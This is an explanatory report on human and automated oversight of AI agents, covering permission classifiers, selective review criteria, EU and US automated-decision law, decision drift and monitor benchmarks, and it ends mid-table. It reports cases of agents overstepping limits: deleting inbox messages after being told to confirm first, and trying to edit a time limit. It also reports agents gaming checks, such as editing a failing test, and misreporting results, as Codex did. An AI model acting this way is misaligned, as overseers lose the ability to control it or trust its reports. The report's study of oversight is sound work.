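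*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first independent evaluation of Anthropic's automatic review. Its tasks deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised, which is where the classifier's known mistakes about consent matter most. Yan notes that on AmPermBench, a benchmark of ambiguous requests, automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far.

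### When nobody can interrupt

Anthropic's alternative to approval relies on people stepping in, which works only if somebody is watching. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Anthropic's August announcement also presents its customer Nuro as an example because it runs research agents overnight and has finished code changes ready for review by morning. Staff who are asleep can't interrupt those agents.

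Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is useless unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to stop it. They describe a test of The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that runs its own experiments. When the experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to change the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A user who saw only that the experiments were still running would have had no reason to press the button. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) likewise warns against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

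An interruption comes too late once an irreversible action is complete. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text the agent was supposed to follow, whereas an approval gate would have blocked each deletion until she approved it.

Anthropic accepts part of this reply. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and in March it wrote that automatic review of such changes was no "drop-in replacement for careful human review". Critics of present-day oversight do not want people to approve everything either. Passi and Singh note that agents lose much of their value if users have to review every action. They would add friction only at selected points, and Mitchell and colleagues would also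 rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. Passi and Singh are also concerned about blame. A developer who clicked "approve" on the deletion would appear responsible for it, even if she could not have known from the request that some of the orders were genuine.

### Machines can still read everything

The argument against having people approve every action is that human attention is limited, and those limits do not apply to a program. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. A higher share of false alarms is also tolerable when a program does the checking. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the March version blocked 0.4% by mistake, which would be about 4,000 a day at the company with a million actions a day. Few of these need to reach a person, because Claude receives the reason for the block and usually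 finds another way. Claude Code returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Machine reading can also deal with the narrow view that misleads human reviewers. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file came from, so that report.csv stays linked to the raw invoices however many times the agent copies or renames it. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it worked as an approval gate for one agent, the share of test runs in which an unsafe action took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. But it can trace a file only if it records every step that produced it. If a step is missing, the monitor reports the result as unknown, and in the version they tested the gate then blocks the action. The need for a complete record is a better argument for reading every action than anything about the individual actions, because a step that looks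 harmless may explain a later request.

Automatic review in Claude Code does not go that far. It is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), but as Anthropic described the design in March, many actions never reach the classifier. Claude can open files, and change those inside the project folder, without a check. Anthropic made this exception to avoid slowing down routine coding, and reasoned that users could review the changes later. The classifier would therefore have checked the shop agent's deletion of the orders but not its edit to the failing test. A monitor could read such edits afterwards without delaying the work, and fatigue would not affect its reviews.

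## How high-stakes decisions are picked out for review

Under selective review, whoever runs the agent sets a criterion in advance, and people examine only the decisions that meet it. All other decisions go ahead without review, so the method depends on how well the criterion picks out the decisions that are worth a person's time.

### The case for reviewing less

Suppose the company reviews only the 8,000 irreversible actions among its daily million. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 40,000 minutes a day, which is full-time work for about 83 people. If those 83 people had to cover all million actions, they would have 2.4 seconds for each. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people spent about 16 seconds on even an ordinary request.

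Selection also raises the share of reviewed actions that are harmful. Suppose the 8,000 selected actions include eight of the day's ten harmful ones. One in every 1,000 reviewed actions is then harmful, instead of one in 100,000. A reviewer who checks 96 a day would see a harmful one about every ten working days, compared with every 208 if every action were reviewed. Reviewers who see fewer requests should also be more alert, although Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

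The weak point is the assumption that eight of the ten harmful actions are selected for review. If only three were, even the most careful reviewers could not stop the other seven. If the number selected fell below some break-even point, the company would do better to spread the same reviewing effort over more actions.

Reviewing only the most important decisions has broad support among specialists. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from AI developers, government institutes, universities and civil society. Its companion report on agents holds that approving every action becomes impossible for people as chains of actions grow longer. It recommends that people decide at set intervention points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Agents that prove reliable can then work with fewer stops.

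Alongside these stops, the report recommends continuous monitoring by programs independent of the agent. Because the report draws heavily on developers' accounts of their own practice, the agreement is better evidence of what the industry considers workable than of how much harm intervention points prevent. The report lets each organisation that uses an agent set the thresholds.

### Five criteria

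The simplest criterion is the size of the possible harm. This works well for payments, where a company can require approval for anything above $500, but most actions have no dollar amount attached. For example, an email that reveals a customer's illness could harm the customer even though it costs nothing to send.

Reversibility means that someone can repair a mistake. A company can judge it roughly by type of action, for example by holding deletions for review and letting edits through. But whether a particular deletion is reversible depends on whether a backup exists, and the command doesn't show that.

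A company can also select decisions for review by their legal effect on a person, such as refusing someone a job or a loan. This includes decisions whose harm the company might never notice, because it falls on the rejected applicant.

The sensitivity of the data matters even when an agent changes nothing, since reading a medical file can breach privacy. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email. It also needed the user's confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences, and it declined some high-risk tasks.

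Finally, the agent can stop when it is unsure. Microsoft has told NIST that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Unlike the other criteria, uncertainty can bring in situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But it depends on the agent recognising its own mistakes, and an agent hijacked by outsiders can't be relied on to stop. Anthropic found that Claude Code checks in with its user more often on complex tasks, which suggests that its questions depend on a task's difficulty. A dangerous action, such as deleting a folder, can be very easy.

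Companies can combine these criteria. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has chosen to approve personally.

### Two hard cases

The online shop has a second agent, which answers customers and may refund up to $500 without approval. Customers discover that it refunds $20 to anyone who complains about a late delivery, even if the parcel arrived on time. It does this 50,000 times, and the shop loses $1,000,000.

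The shop's coding agent deletes a folder called "temporary" to free up space on a server. An accountant had put the only copy of last year's accounts in that folder.

| Criterion, applied to one action at a time | 50,000 refunds of $20 | Deleting the "temporary" folder |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm: hold payments over $500 | Missed, because each payment is $20 | Missed, because a deletion has no price |
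| Reversibility: hold whatever nobody can undo | Missed, because the shop could reclaim any one refund | Caught only if the rule covers all permanent deletions or checks for another copy |
| Legal effect: hold decisions on jobs, credit and similar matters | Missed | Missed |
| Sensitivity: hold actions on data labelled sensitive | Missed, unless every order counts as sensitive | Missed, because nobody had labelled the folder |
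| Uncertainty: hold whatever the agent is unsure about | Missed, because the agent's rule seems clear | Missed, because the folder's name seems clear |

The shop needs to limit the total refunded. If it holds all further refunds once the day's total reaches $10,000, and the complaints all arrive in one day, the agent stops after 500 refunds and the shop loses 1% of the $1 million. But if the same 50,000 refunds are spread evenly over a year, they total about $2,740 a day (137 refunds) and never reach the limit. The shop could compare refunds for late deliveries with the number of parcels that really were late, but somebody would have to think of making that comparison.

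A limit on the total also works only if a program counts every refund, so selective review by people depends here on a complete count. If the shop ran 20 copies of the agent, each with its own daily limit of $10,000, they could pay out $200,000 a day. The shop could also have reviewed the agent's rule for late deliveries, which decided all 50,000 refunds. A person who checked the first ten refunds against the delivery records would probably have noticed the mistake.

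Holding every permanent deletion for review would have stopped the agent from deleting the folder, at least until somebody approved the request. But coding agents delete temporary files all the time. If the company's agents did so 5,000 times a day, reviewers would see 5,000 almost identical requests, and the request to delete this folder would include the same name that had misled the agent.

It would be better for a program to compare the folder with the backups to see whether another copy exists. The company could also make deletions reversible by having agents move files to a recycle bin that it empties after 30 days. Google Cloud has proposed a similar but larger-scale "undo stack" that bundles an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. Neither method helps with a sent email, but making deletions reversible leaves fewer for people to review.

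### Where European law draws the line

European law mainly selects decisions by their effect on a person. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, the kind of actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. A customer-service agent that pays refunds has to meet transparency and data-protection rules, but it counts as high-risk only if it is part of decisions on credit or insurance. The shop could lose its million dollars without its agent counting as high-risk. The legal categories are reasonable for protecting people from decisions made about them, but a company that reviewed only the decisions in those categories would miss both hard cases.

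The oldest of these rules is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

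Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an AI recruitment agent rejects 950 of 1,000 applicants and nobody reviews the rejections, they fall under the article, but they do not if a recruiter reads the applications and makes up her own mind. European data-protection authorities do not count a token gesture, such as approving all 950 rejections with one click, as human involvement. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

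The EU AI Act selects whole systems rather than single decisions. Annex III lists eight areas in which a system counts as high-risk because of its intended use, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. Article 6(3) then exempts a system in these areas if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption covers four kinds of task, which a recruitment department could use as follows:

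| Exempt task | Example in recruitment |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Putting all CVs into the same format |
| Improving the result of work a person has already finished | Polishing the wording of a recruiter's letter |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing the human judgment | Pointing out that one recruiter scores far lower than the others |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating applications before a recruiter reads them |

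The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, uses their personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. An agent that ranks applicants by how well they would do the job is therefore high-risk, even if its provider calls the ranking preparatory.

A narrow task can still decide an outcome. The Act's preamble gives detecting duplicates among a large number of applications as an example of a narrow procedural task. If the program mistakes two applicants with the same name for one person and the employer discards the second application, the second applicant loses her chance at the job without being assessed.

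The provider of a system first decides whether it is high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a March 2023 exercise by the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation, in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The Act did not yet have its final wording, so the share may be lower now. General-purpose agents are also hard to classify, because the same agent can tidy a calendar and screen job applicants.

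Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or reverse what it has done. The article does not list the decisions that a person must review, so someone still has to choose them. A recruitment agent's interview invitations and rejections come under the same general duty. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or tell the organisation using it which measures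 to take. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not clearly oblige that organisation to carry out complex measures, although the organisation must assign competent people to oversee the system.

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate start on 2 August 2028.

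### "Consequential decisions" in Colorado

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on high-stakes automated decisions. The law regulated "high-risk" AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in "consequential decisions", according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It never took effect in that form. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, which starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

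Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps the term "consequential decision" for a decision about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services. Some decisions on prices and terms also count if they are likely to shut a person out. The law applies when a program's output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A ranking, score or recommendation can be enough even if a person makes the final choice. The law therefore covers many decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out because they aren't solely automated.

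The law excludes low-stakes and routine decisions, such as scheduling, customer service triage and administrative routing, only if they do not materially influence a person's access to one of the seven areas. An agent that schedules job interviews would normally be exempt. But if it offered appointments only on weekday mornings, and applicants who already had jobs dropped out, the exemption would be doubtful. The employer would have to look at who got an interview rather than rely on the name of the task.

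Colorado also places human review after the decision, unlike the approval gates that AI developers use, which come before an action. When a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what role the program played. The person can then ask for a human review, which the company must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The people harmed pick out their own cases, so the company does not have to predict which decisions will be harmful. But they can do this only if they understand what happened, and a review cannot get them a flat that someone else has already rented. Nobody is likely to ask for a review of a mistaken decision in their favour, such as an undeserved refund.

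The law requires reviewers to be trained for the task and to have the authority to overturn the decision. They must consider the underlying evidence, must not default to the program's output, and must have enough information to understand how the program reached that output. The developer who approves code she has not read would not meet most of these requirements. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant who gets a careless review cannot sue under it.

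Other states have chosen narrower rules for employment. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses (National Law Review, 2026).

### When employers judge their own scope

New York City has the longest experience with a law of this kind. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year, and must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

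The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses the score to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score a weight of 40% and two interviews 30% each therefore needs an audit. Another employer that uses the same software but gives the score 32% and the interviews 34% each does not, as long as the score is never used to overrule the interviewers. Applicants cannot see these weights, which may have little to do with how much recruiters rely on the score.

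In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look at the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. They found published audits from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13, or about 3%. An employer without an audit may be ignoring the law, but it may also not use such a tool, have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or still be waiting for an auditor. Nobody outside the company can tell which is true, and the researchers call this state of public knowledge "null compliance".

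The audits that employers published are hard to interpret for the same reason. Auditors compare how often a tool selects members of different groups. If it selects 50% of the men and 35% of the women, the ratio is 0.7. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but employers with worse results could have kept them private or decided that the law did not apply to them. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later searched for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116, but the larger number does not remove this uncertainty, because employers could still choose whether to publish.

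Enforcement did little to clear it up. The city relied on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they have not heard of, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints by the time their study appeared. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, whereas the Comptroller's auditors found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) from the compliance blog RiskTemplate. These were potential violations, and they do not show how common violations are across the city.

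The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says officials had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. These employers most needed checking. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

A company that decides which of its agents' actions are high-stakes has the same freedom as these employers. It may report that people reviewed every high-stakes action last month when its threshold was $500 and its agents were paying out $20 at a time. An outsider could check that claim with the exact criterion and a log that includes the actions the criterion excluded, both of which the students in New York lacked. Checking whether the right actions were selected for review therefore requires a complete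 record.

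## How decisions move to parts of a system nobody planned to watch

Decision drift happens when the choice that settles an outcome moves away from the point where somebody reviews it. When the online shop's coding agent changed the failing test, that small edit determined whether the new code went live. Anybody would have looked for that choice at the release, and nobody had planned to check the edit.

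Drift is a particular problem for selective review, because a list of high-stakes decisions can be out of date a month after somebody writes it. It also affects companies that read every action, since the monitor still has to notice which action determined the outcome. An earlier step can settle a decision, many small steps can add up to it, or a component that nobody listed can take it over. A kind of action that used to be harmless can also become serious.

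### A score that settles the loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and uses that group's past behaviour to estimate how likely that person is to repay a loan. Lenders receive the result as a score.

The dispute in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information to its partners, who made the actual decisions.

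OQ complained to the data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who turned her down, and she then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court observed that the score normally determines whether a lender offers a contract and on what terms. The court also noted that if only the lender's last step counted as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, OQ would have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it but no way to get that information. SCHUFA would not have to provide it, because it would not have made the decision, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court called this a gap in legal protection and asked the CJEU how to interpret the article.

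On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract, as the law firm Michalsons quotes the ruling. National Law Review reads the judgment to mean that it is enough for the score to make the person ineligible in practice and for the lender then to turn her down, even if the refusal is not automatic. Lölfing and Boardman state the wider lesson in their title, *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. OQ's case went back to Wiesbaden, where the court still had to decide whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring.

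Under the ruling, the decision is made wherever the outcome is settled, so somebody has to find out how strongly lenders rely on the score. Suppose a bank's staff agree with the score in 990 of 1,000 applications. They may be deferring to it, or they may have read the rest of each application and reached the same conclusion. The bank could find out by giving two groups of staff the same test applications with different scores. If the staff's answers change with the scores, the score settles the loan, even if a staff member signs the letter.

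An AI agent can similarly settle a matter by choosing what people read. Suppose the shop's board has to decide whether to renew its contract with a delivery firm, and an agent turns 40 reports on the firm into a one-page summary. The agent leaves out 300 lost parcels because they were all in one region and the firm's national figures look good. Every sentence in the summary is true, and the board votes to renew after discussing it for an hour.

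The directors made the decision themselves, and their vote would count as high-stakes by almost any criterion. But they never knew about the lost parcels, so they could not take them into account. Writing a summary costs nothing, changes no records and is easy to undo, so it would not meet the usual criteria for review. To catch the omission, a monitor would have to compare the summary with all 40 reports and know what the directors would have cared about. The board could ask a second agent to list what the first one left out, but that agent would then choose which omissions to mention.

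### Small steps that add up

In the United States, banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000 to the government. Someone with $45,000 in cash could stay under the threshold by depositing $9,000 on each of five days. US law therefore makes it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report, and banks must add up a customer's cash deposits from the same day and look for suspicious patterns. These rules are needed because the depositor chooses the size of each deposit.

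A person who splits deposits usually wants to hide something, but an agent can split a decision just by working in small steps. Suppose the shop lets a pricing agent change any price by up to 5% a day without approval. One product sells well, so the agent raises its price by 5% each morning after checking that the previous day's sales held up. After 14 days the price is

1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98

times what it was. The shop would never have let the agent double a price without asking, yet the agent has almost done so without breaking its rule.

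The shop can fix this by comparing each new price with the last one a person approved, instead of with yesterday's. The agent would then have to ask on the second day, when the total increase reached 10.25%. But it could still raise the shop's whole price level without asking, by raising the prices of 2,000 products by 4% each. To catch that, somebody has to think of adding up changes across products as well as over time, much as with the shop's 50,000 small refunds.

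### Work that moves to an unlisted component

A decision can also move entirely to another part of the system. Many agents can start other agents, called subagents, to do part of a job. The shop's coding agent might have a subagent list the duplicate orders and then delete every order on the list. If the company monitors only the main agent, the monitoring covers the request, the list and a deletion that matches it. The unmonitored subagent decides whether two identical orders are a mistake or two real purchases.

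Shared memory, a store of notes that agents write and other agents read later, can have the same effect. If a customer-service agent writes "late parcel: refund $20" in it, every other agent may start applying a rule that no person approved. The record of each refund will show an agent correctly following its notes. The first agent made the decision when it wrote the note, but a company that lists its agents' payments as high-stakes has no reason to list their notes.

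The component does not have to be an AI system. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex five research tasks. In one, Codex had to compare a new search method with saved results from an older one on 24 problems. When a Windows permission error blocked the usual way of running the programs, Codex switched to a fallback. The older method had used a separate stream of random numbers for each problem, but the fallback used one stream for all 24, so the two methods were no longer compared under the same conditions. Codex mentioned the fallback but reported that the configuration was the same.

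In another task, Codex reported that a check of a live online service had passed. But the check had only read a stored answer, and Codex had sent the service no request. The software that stored old answers to save money had determined the result.

These two cases show how the choice moves, but they give little evidence of how often it happens, because Sun and colleagues ran each task once in each set-up. In the first case, the moved choice did no damage. When Codex restored the separate random numbers and reran the comparison, the new method's lead grew slightly. An unlisted component can also be a whole workload. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in some of its cybersecurity tests.

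### Harmless actions that become serious

An action can also stay the same while its consequences grow. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes this in the Dutch office for student grants. In the mid-1960s, the office's first computers stored information about students and printed the officials' decisions. Automating one step required the office to standardise the step before it, so the computer gradually took over more of the assessment. By the early 1980s the officials were still formally responsible, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. After a 1986 law confirmed the change, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

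The office later connected its system to those of other agencies to use income data from the tax authority and personal data from municipalities. Bovens and Zouridis point out that such a link looks technical but can have political consequences, because it gives the office and the tax authority a reason to use the same definition of income. A tax official who adjusts that definition could then also change what students receive.

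Agents can gain connections much faster. Suppose an agent labels some of the shop's customers "late payer" so that they get an earlier reminder. A customer with a wrong label gets one unnecessary email, so the shop reasonably treats labelling as routine. Six months later, the shop connects the customer database to a second agent that decides who may buy on credit. The first agent works as before, but its wrong labels now lead the second agent to refuse customers credit. New abilities can also make an agent's mistakes more serious. A coding agent's suggestions are harmless while a developer has to type them in, but they can do damage once the agent can run them itself.

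### From officials to system designers

In these examples, decisions can move out of review without anyone intending it. The pricing agent kept to its limit, and the Dutch office wanted to process more applications. Bovens and Zouridis focus mainly on what happened in that office to discretion, an official's freedom to decide within the rules.

Before computers, the officials who awarded student grants had a great deal of discretion. They sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department once decided that a student who arrived by car could pay for his own education. Computers ended such judgments, but somebody still had to turn the law into a program by defining vague terms and deciding how one process should feed into the next. Bovens and Zouridis argue that the system designers, legal staff and computer experts who made these choices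 had taken over the officials' power to shape policy. In one case they programmed a reading of the rules on students' travel expenses that the administrative court later rejected. The program applied that reading to every applicant, whereas an official who misread the rules would have affected only his own applicants.

Speeding fines changed in a similar way. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded the speed and a central computer sent out fixed fines. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign, so whoever wrote that rule had decided all such cases in advance.

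Bovens and Zouridis see benefits in this change as well as losses. It left less room for officials' prejudices, and they cite research which found that decisions became legally sounder with computer support. But they worry that the controls on discretion, such as a superior's signature, had been built around officials handling individual cases, and they ask who checks the designers. Their evidence comes from two Dutch agencies that apply detailed rules to huge numbers of cases, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. In *Automated Discretion* (2020), Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens later applied the same description to organisations that had once employed many officials to judge cases one by one.

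### From judges to prosecutors

Criminologists have a similar theory about the courts: when a state limits judges' freedom in sentencing, prosecutors may gain that freedom, because they choose the charges and negotiate plea bargains. Researchers call this hydraulic displacement, after the way a liquid pushed down in one place rises in another. *Displaced Discretion* warns that, if so, sentencing guidelines might only move unfairness "upstream". It also notes that little research has tested the theory, because data on what prosecutors do before a conviction are scarce.

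Minnesota was a good place to test whether limiting judges' discretion moves it to prosecutors. Under the guidelines that the state introduced in 1980, a sentence depended only on the severity of the offence and the offender's criminal record, but the guidelines put no limits on prosecutors. In *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing*, Miethe (1987) compared 1,273 people convicted of serious crimes in eight counties before the guidelines with 1,369 from the first 18 months under them and 1,738 from the following year. If discretion had moved to prosecutors, he expected plea bargains to become more common and to depend more on who the defendant was.

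| Share of convicted defendants who received | 1978 | 1980–81 | 1981–82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dismissed charge | 33% | 32% | 39% |
| A reduced charge | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| A concession on the sentence | 56% | 41% | 47% |
| Any of these | 76% | 65% | 75% |

Bargains did not become more common overall, and prosecutors did not start with more serious charges to gain bargaining room. A defendant's sex, race, marital status and employment did not matter appreciably more than before. Some gaps did change. By the last period, unemployed defendants were about 11 percentage points less likely than others to get a sentence concession, a gap that had not existed in 1978. Single, unemployed men from ethnic minorities had been 17.5 points less likely to get one in 1978, but that difference disappeared. Miethe concluded that displacement "is not inevitable".

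Miethe's figures for Ramsey County, which includes St. Paul, fit the theory better. In 1978, after adjusting for differences between the cases, defendants there were about 14 points more likely to get a concession on the sentence than those in the six smaller counties. By the last period they were 54 points less likely. Over the same years, their advantage in getting a charge dismissed grew from 14 points to 37. Prosecutors in St. Paul seem to have shifted their bargaining from sentences, which the guidelines now restricted, to charges, which remained unrestricted. Miethe treated this as a difference between counties because his main question was whether bargaining had become more socially biased.

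Later evidence is mixed. A comparison of counties in Maryland with King County, Washington, contradicts Miethe and supports the view that strict guidelines shift substantial discretion to prosecutors. More defendants in the Maryland counties bargained a serious charge down to a minor conviction, but each such bargain changed the sentence more in King County. Counting bargains, as Miethe did, can therefore hide how much they affect sentences. In Washington, D.C., by contrast, most changes in plea bargaining after the city adopted guidelines were not statistically significant.

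Limiting one decision-maker therefore does not always shift the decision to another. Miethe thought prosecutors held back because they worked every day with the same judges and defence lawyers, some offices had their own bargaining policies, and they expected the state to regulate them next. These restraints apply to people with colleagues and careers, so the Minnesota result is only weak reassurance about AI agents.

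### Can a monitor find the choices that users never saw?

If a company cannot predict where decisions will move, it could have a monitor look for them. To test this, Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, which has three sets of 100 software examples.

In the first set, SpecGAP, the researchers deleted four or five requirements from each program's description but left the program unchanged. The monitor had to find the rules that the program still followed but the description no longer mentioned. In the second set, SilentSwap, they made five changes to each program that contradicted its description but left it passing its existing tests. The third set, FeedbackTrace, uses real sessions between people and coding agents. Each record stops just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions, such as a clean-up that could delete data the user wanted to keep. The monitor had to name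 that decision without seeing the objection.

Eight AI models served as monitors, first working from the ordinary files and records, and then with a program that groups related material, for instance by putting each request next to the actions and replies that followed it. The scores run from 0 to 1, and each set has its own measure.

| Set | What the score measures | Ordinary records | Grouped records |
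|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the missing rules without naming false ones | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Pointing to the changed lines of code | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | Describing the decision the user objected to | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

Grouping the records usually helped the monitors find the right place, but it helped less with understanding what the agent had decided. Sun and colleagues examined the errors that three of the monitors made with the grouped records. In FeedbackTrace, each monitor failed to describe the decision fully in 55 to 66 of the 100 sessions, depending on the monitor and on which AI model marked the answers. The monitor had received the events it needed in every one of these failures. A company using such a monitor could report that it had read 100% of the actions and still have missed many of the choices its users cared about.

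Long records made the task harder. With ordinary records, the three monitors cited at least one of the right events in 67% of sessions in the shortest third but only 42% in the longest third. This is a problem for oversight because people most need help with the long sessions they cannot read themselves.

In the main test, the monitors knew that every FeedbackTrace session contained a decision worth raising, but a monitor in real use has to judge that first. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 such sessions with 50 that contained nothing worth raising. With ordinary records, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the sessions with a decision worth raising and 88% of those without one, so its flags were almost no help in telling them apart. GLM-5.3 flagged 46% and 36%. With the grouped records, GLM-5.3 improved to 54% and 16%, which would still mean a false alarm in about one of every six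 sessions with nothing worth raising.

Some of these results may understate what monitors can do, because Sun and colleagues ran the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low. They also tested only software work. AI models marked many of the answers, and the two markers differed by almost 0.1 on average when judging descriptions of the decision in FeedbackTrace. The test is too easy in one respect, because FeedbackTrace contains only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. It leaves out drift that nobody notices, which is the most worrying kind.

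### Redrawing the list

A company can reply that this drift only means it needs a better list. Once it knows that a score settles loans, it can review the score. The CJEU in effect did this when it treated SCHUFA's score, rather than the lender's later step, as the decision. The company can also limit the total change in a price, extend its monitor to subagents, and check what a label does before connecting the database to something new. Updating a list with experience takes much less work than treating every action as a possible high-stakes decision, and Miethe's results suggest that some rules don't push decisions elsewhere.

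People usually correct the list only after the harm. OQ complained in October 2018, after the lender had refused her, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later. The Dutch court rejected a reading of the travel rules that the designers had already built into the system. How much this delay matters depends on the harm. If the shop notices the mistaken refunds after the first ten, it has lost $200 and can fix the rule. If an agent has deleted the only copy of the accounts, adding deletions to the list will not restore the accounts.

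A company can make some corrections earlier by reviewing the list whenever it changes the system. Before it lets a second agent use the customer database, for example, it can check which existing labels would then affect somebody's credit. This works for new connections and new abilities because the company knows when they are added. It works less well for a price that rises a little every day or a rule that one agent leaves in another's notes, because the company makes no change that would prompt a review.

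To find those cases, a reviewer has to work backwards from outcomes. Each week the reviewer could take a few results, such as a doubled price or a renewed contract, and trace each one to the step that settled it. This requires a record of the steps that were not on the list, and a reviewer who can recognise the decisive one. The monitors in FeedbackTrace often could not do so, even when they were shown the right events.

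## The arithmetic of full, partial and sampled coverage

A list that misses some harmful actions can still be better than reading everything, provided reviewers read the listed actions much more carefully. We can calculate how good the list has to be for the earlier example of a company whose agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. The rates below are invented unless a source is named.

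### Reading everything

Suppose a monitor reads every action. Its detection rate, the share of harmful actions it flags, is 90%, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it flags, is 0.1%. Each day brings

10 × 0.90 = 9 harmful actions caught

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

An alarm takes longer to check than an ordinary action takes to read, because the reviewer has to find out what the agent was doing. At ten minutes each, 1,009 alarms take 168 hours, or full-time work for 21 people. Only one alarm in 112 is real, so a reviewer who checks 48 a day will see a real one about every 2.3 working days.

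The false alarm rate matters far more for staffing than the detection rate does:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Reviewers needed | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
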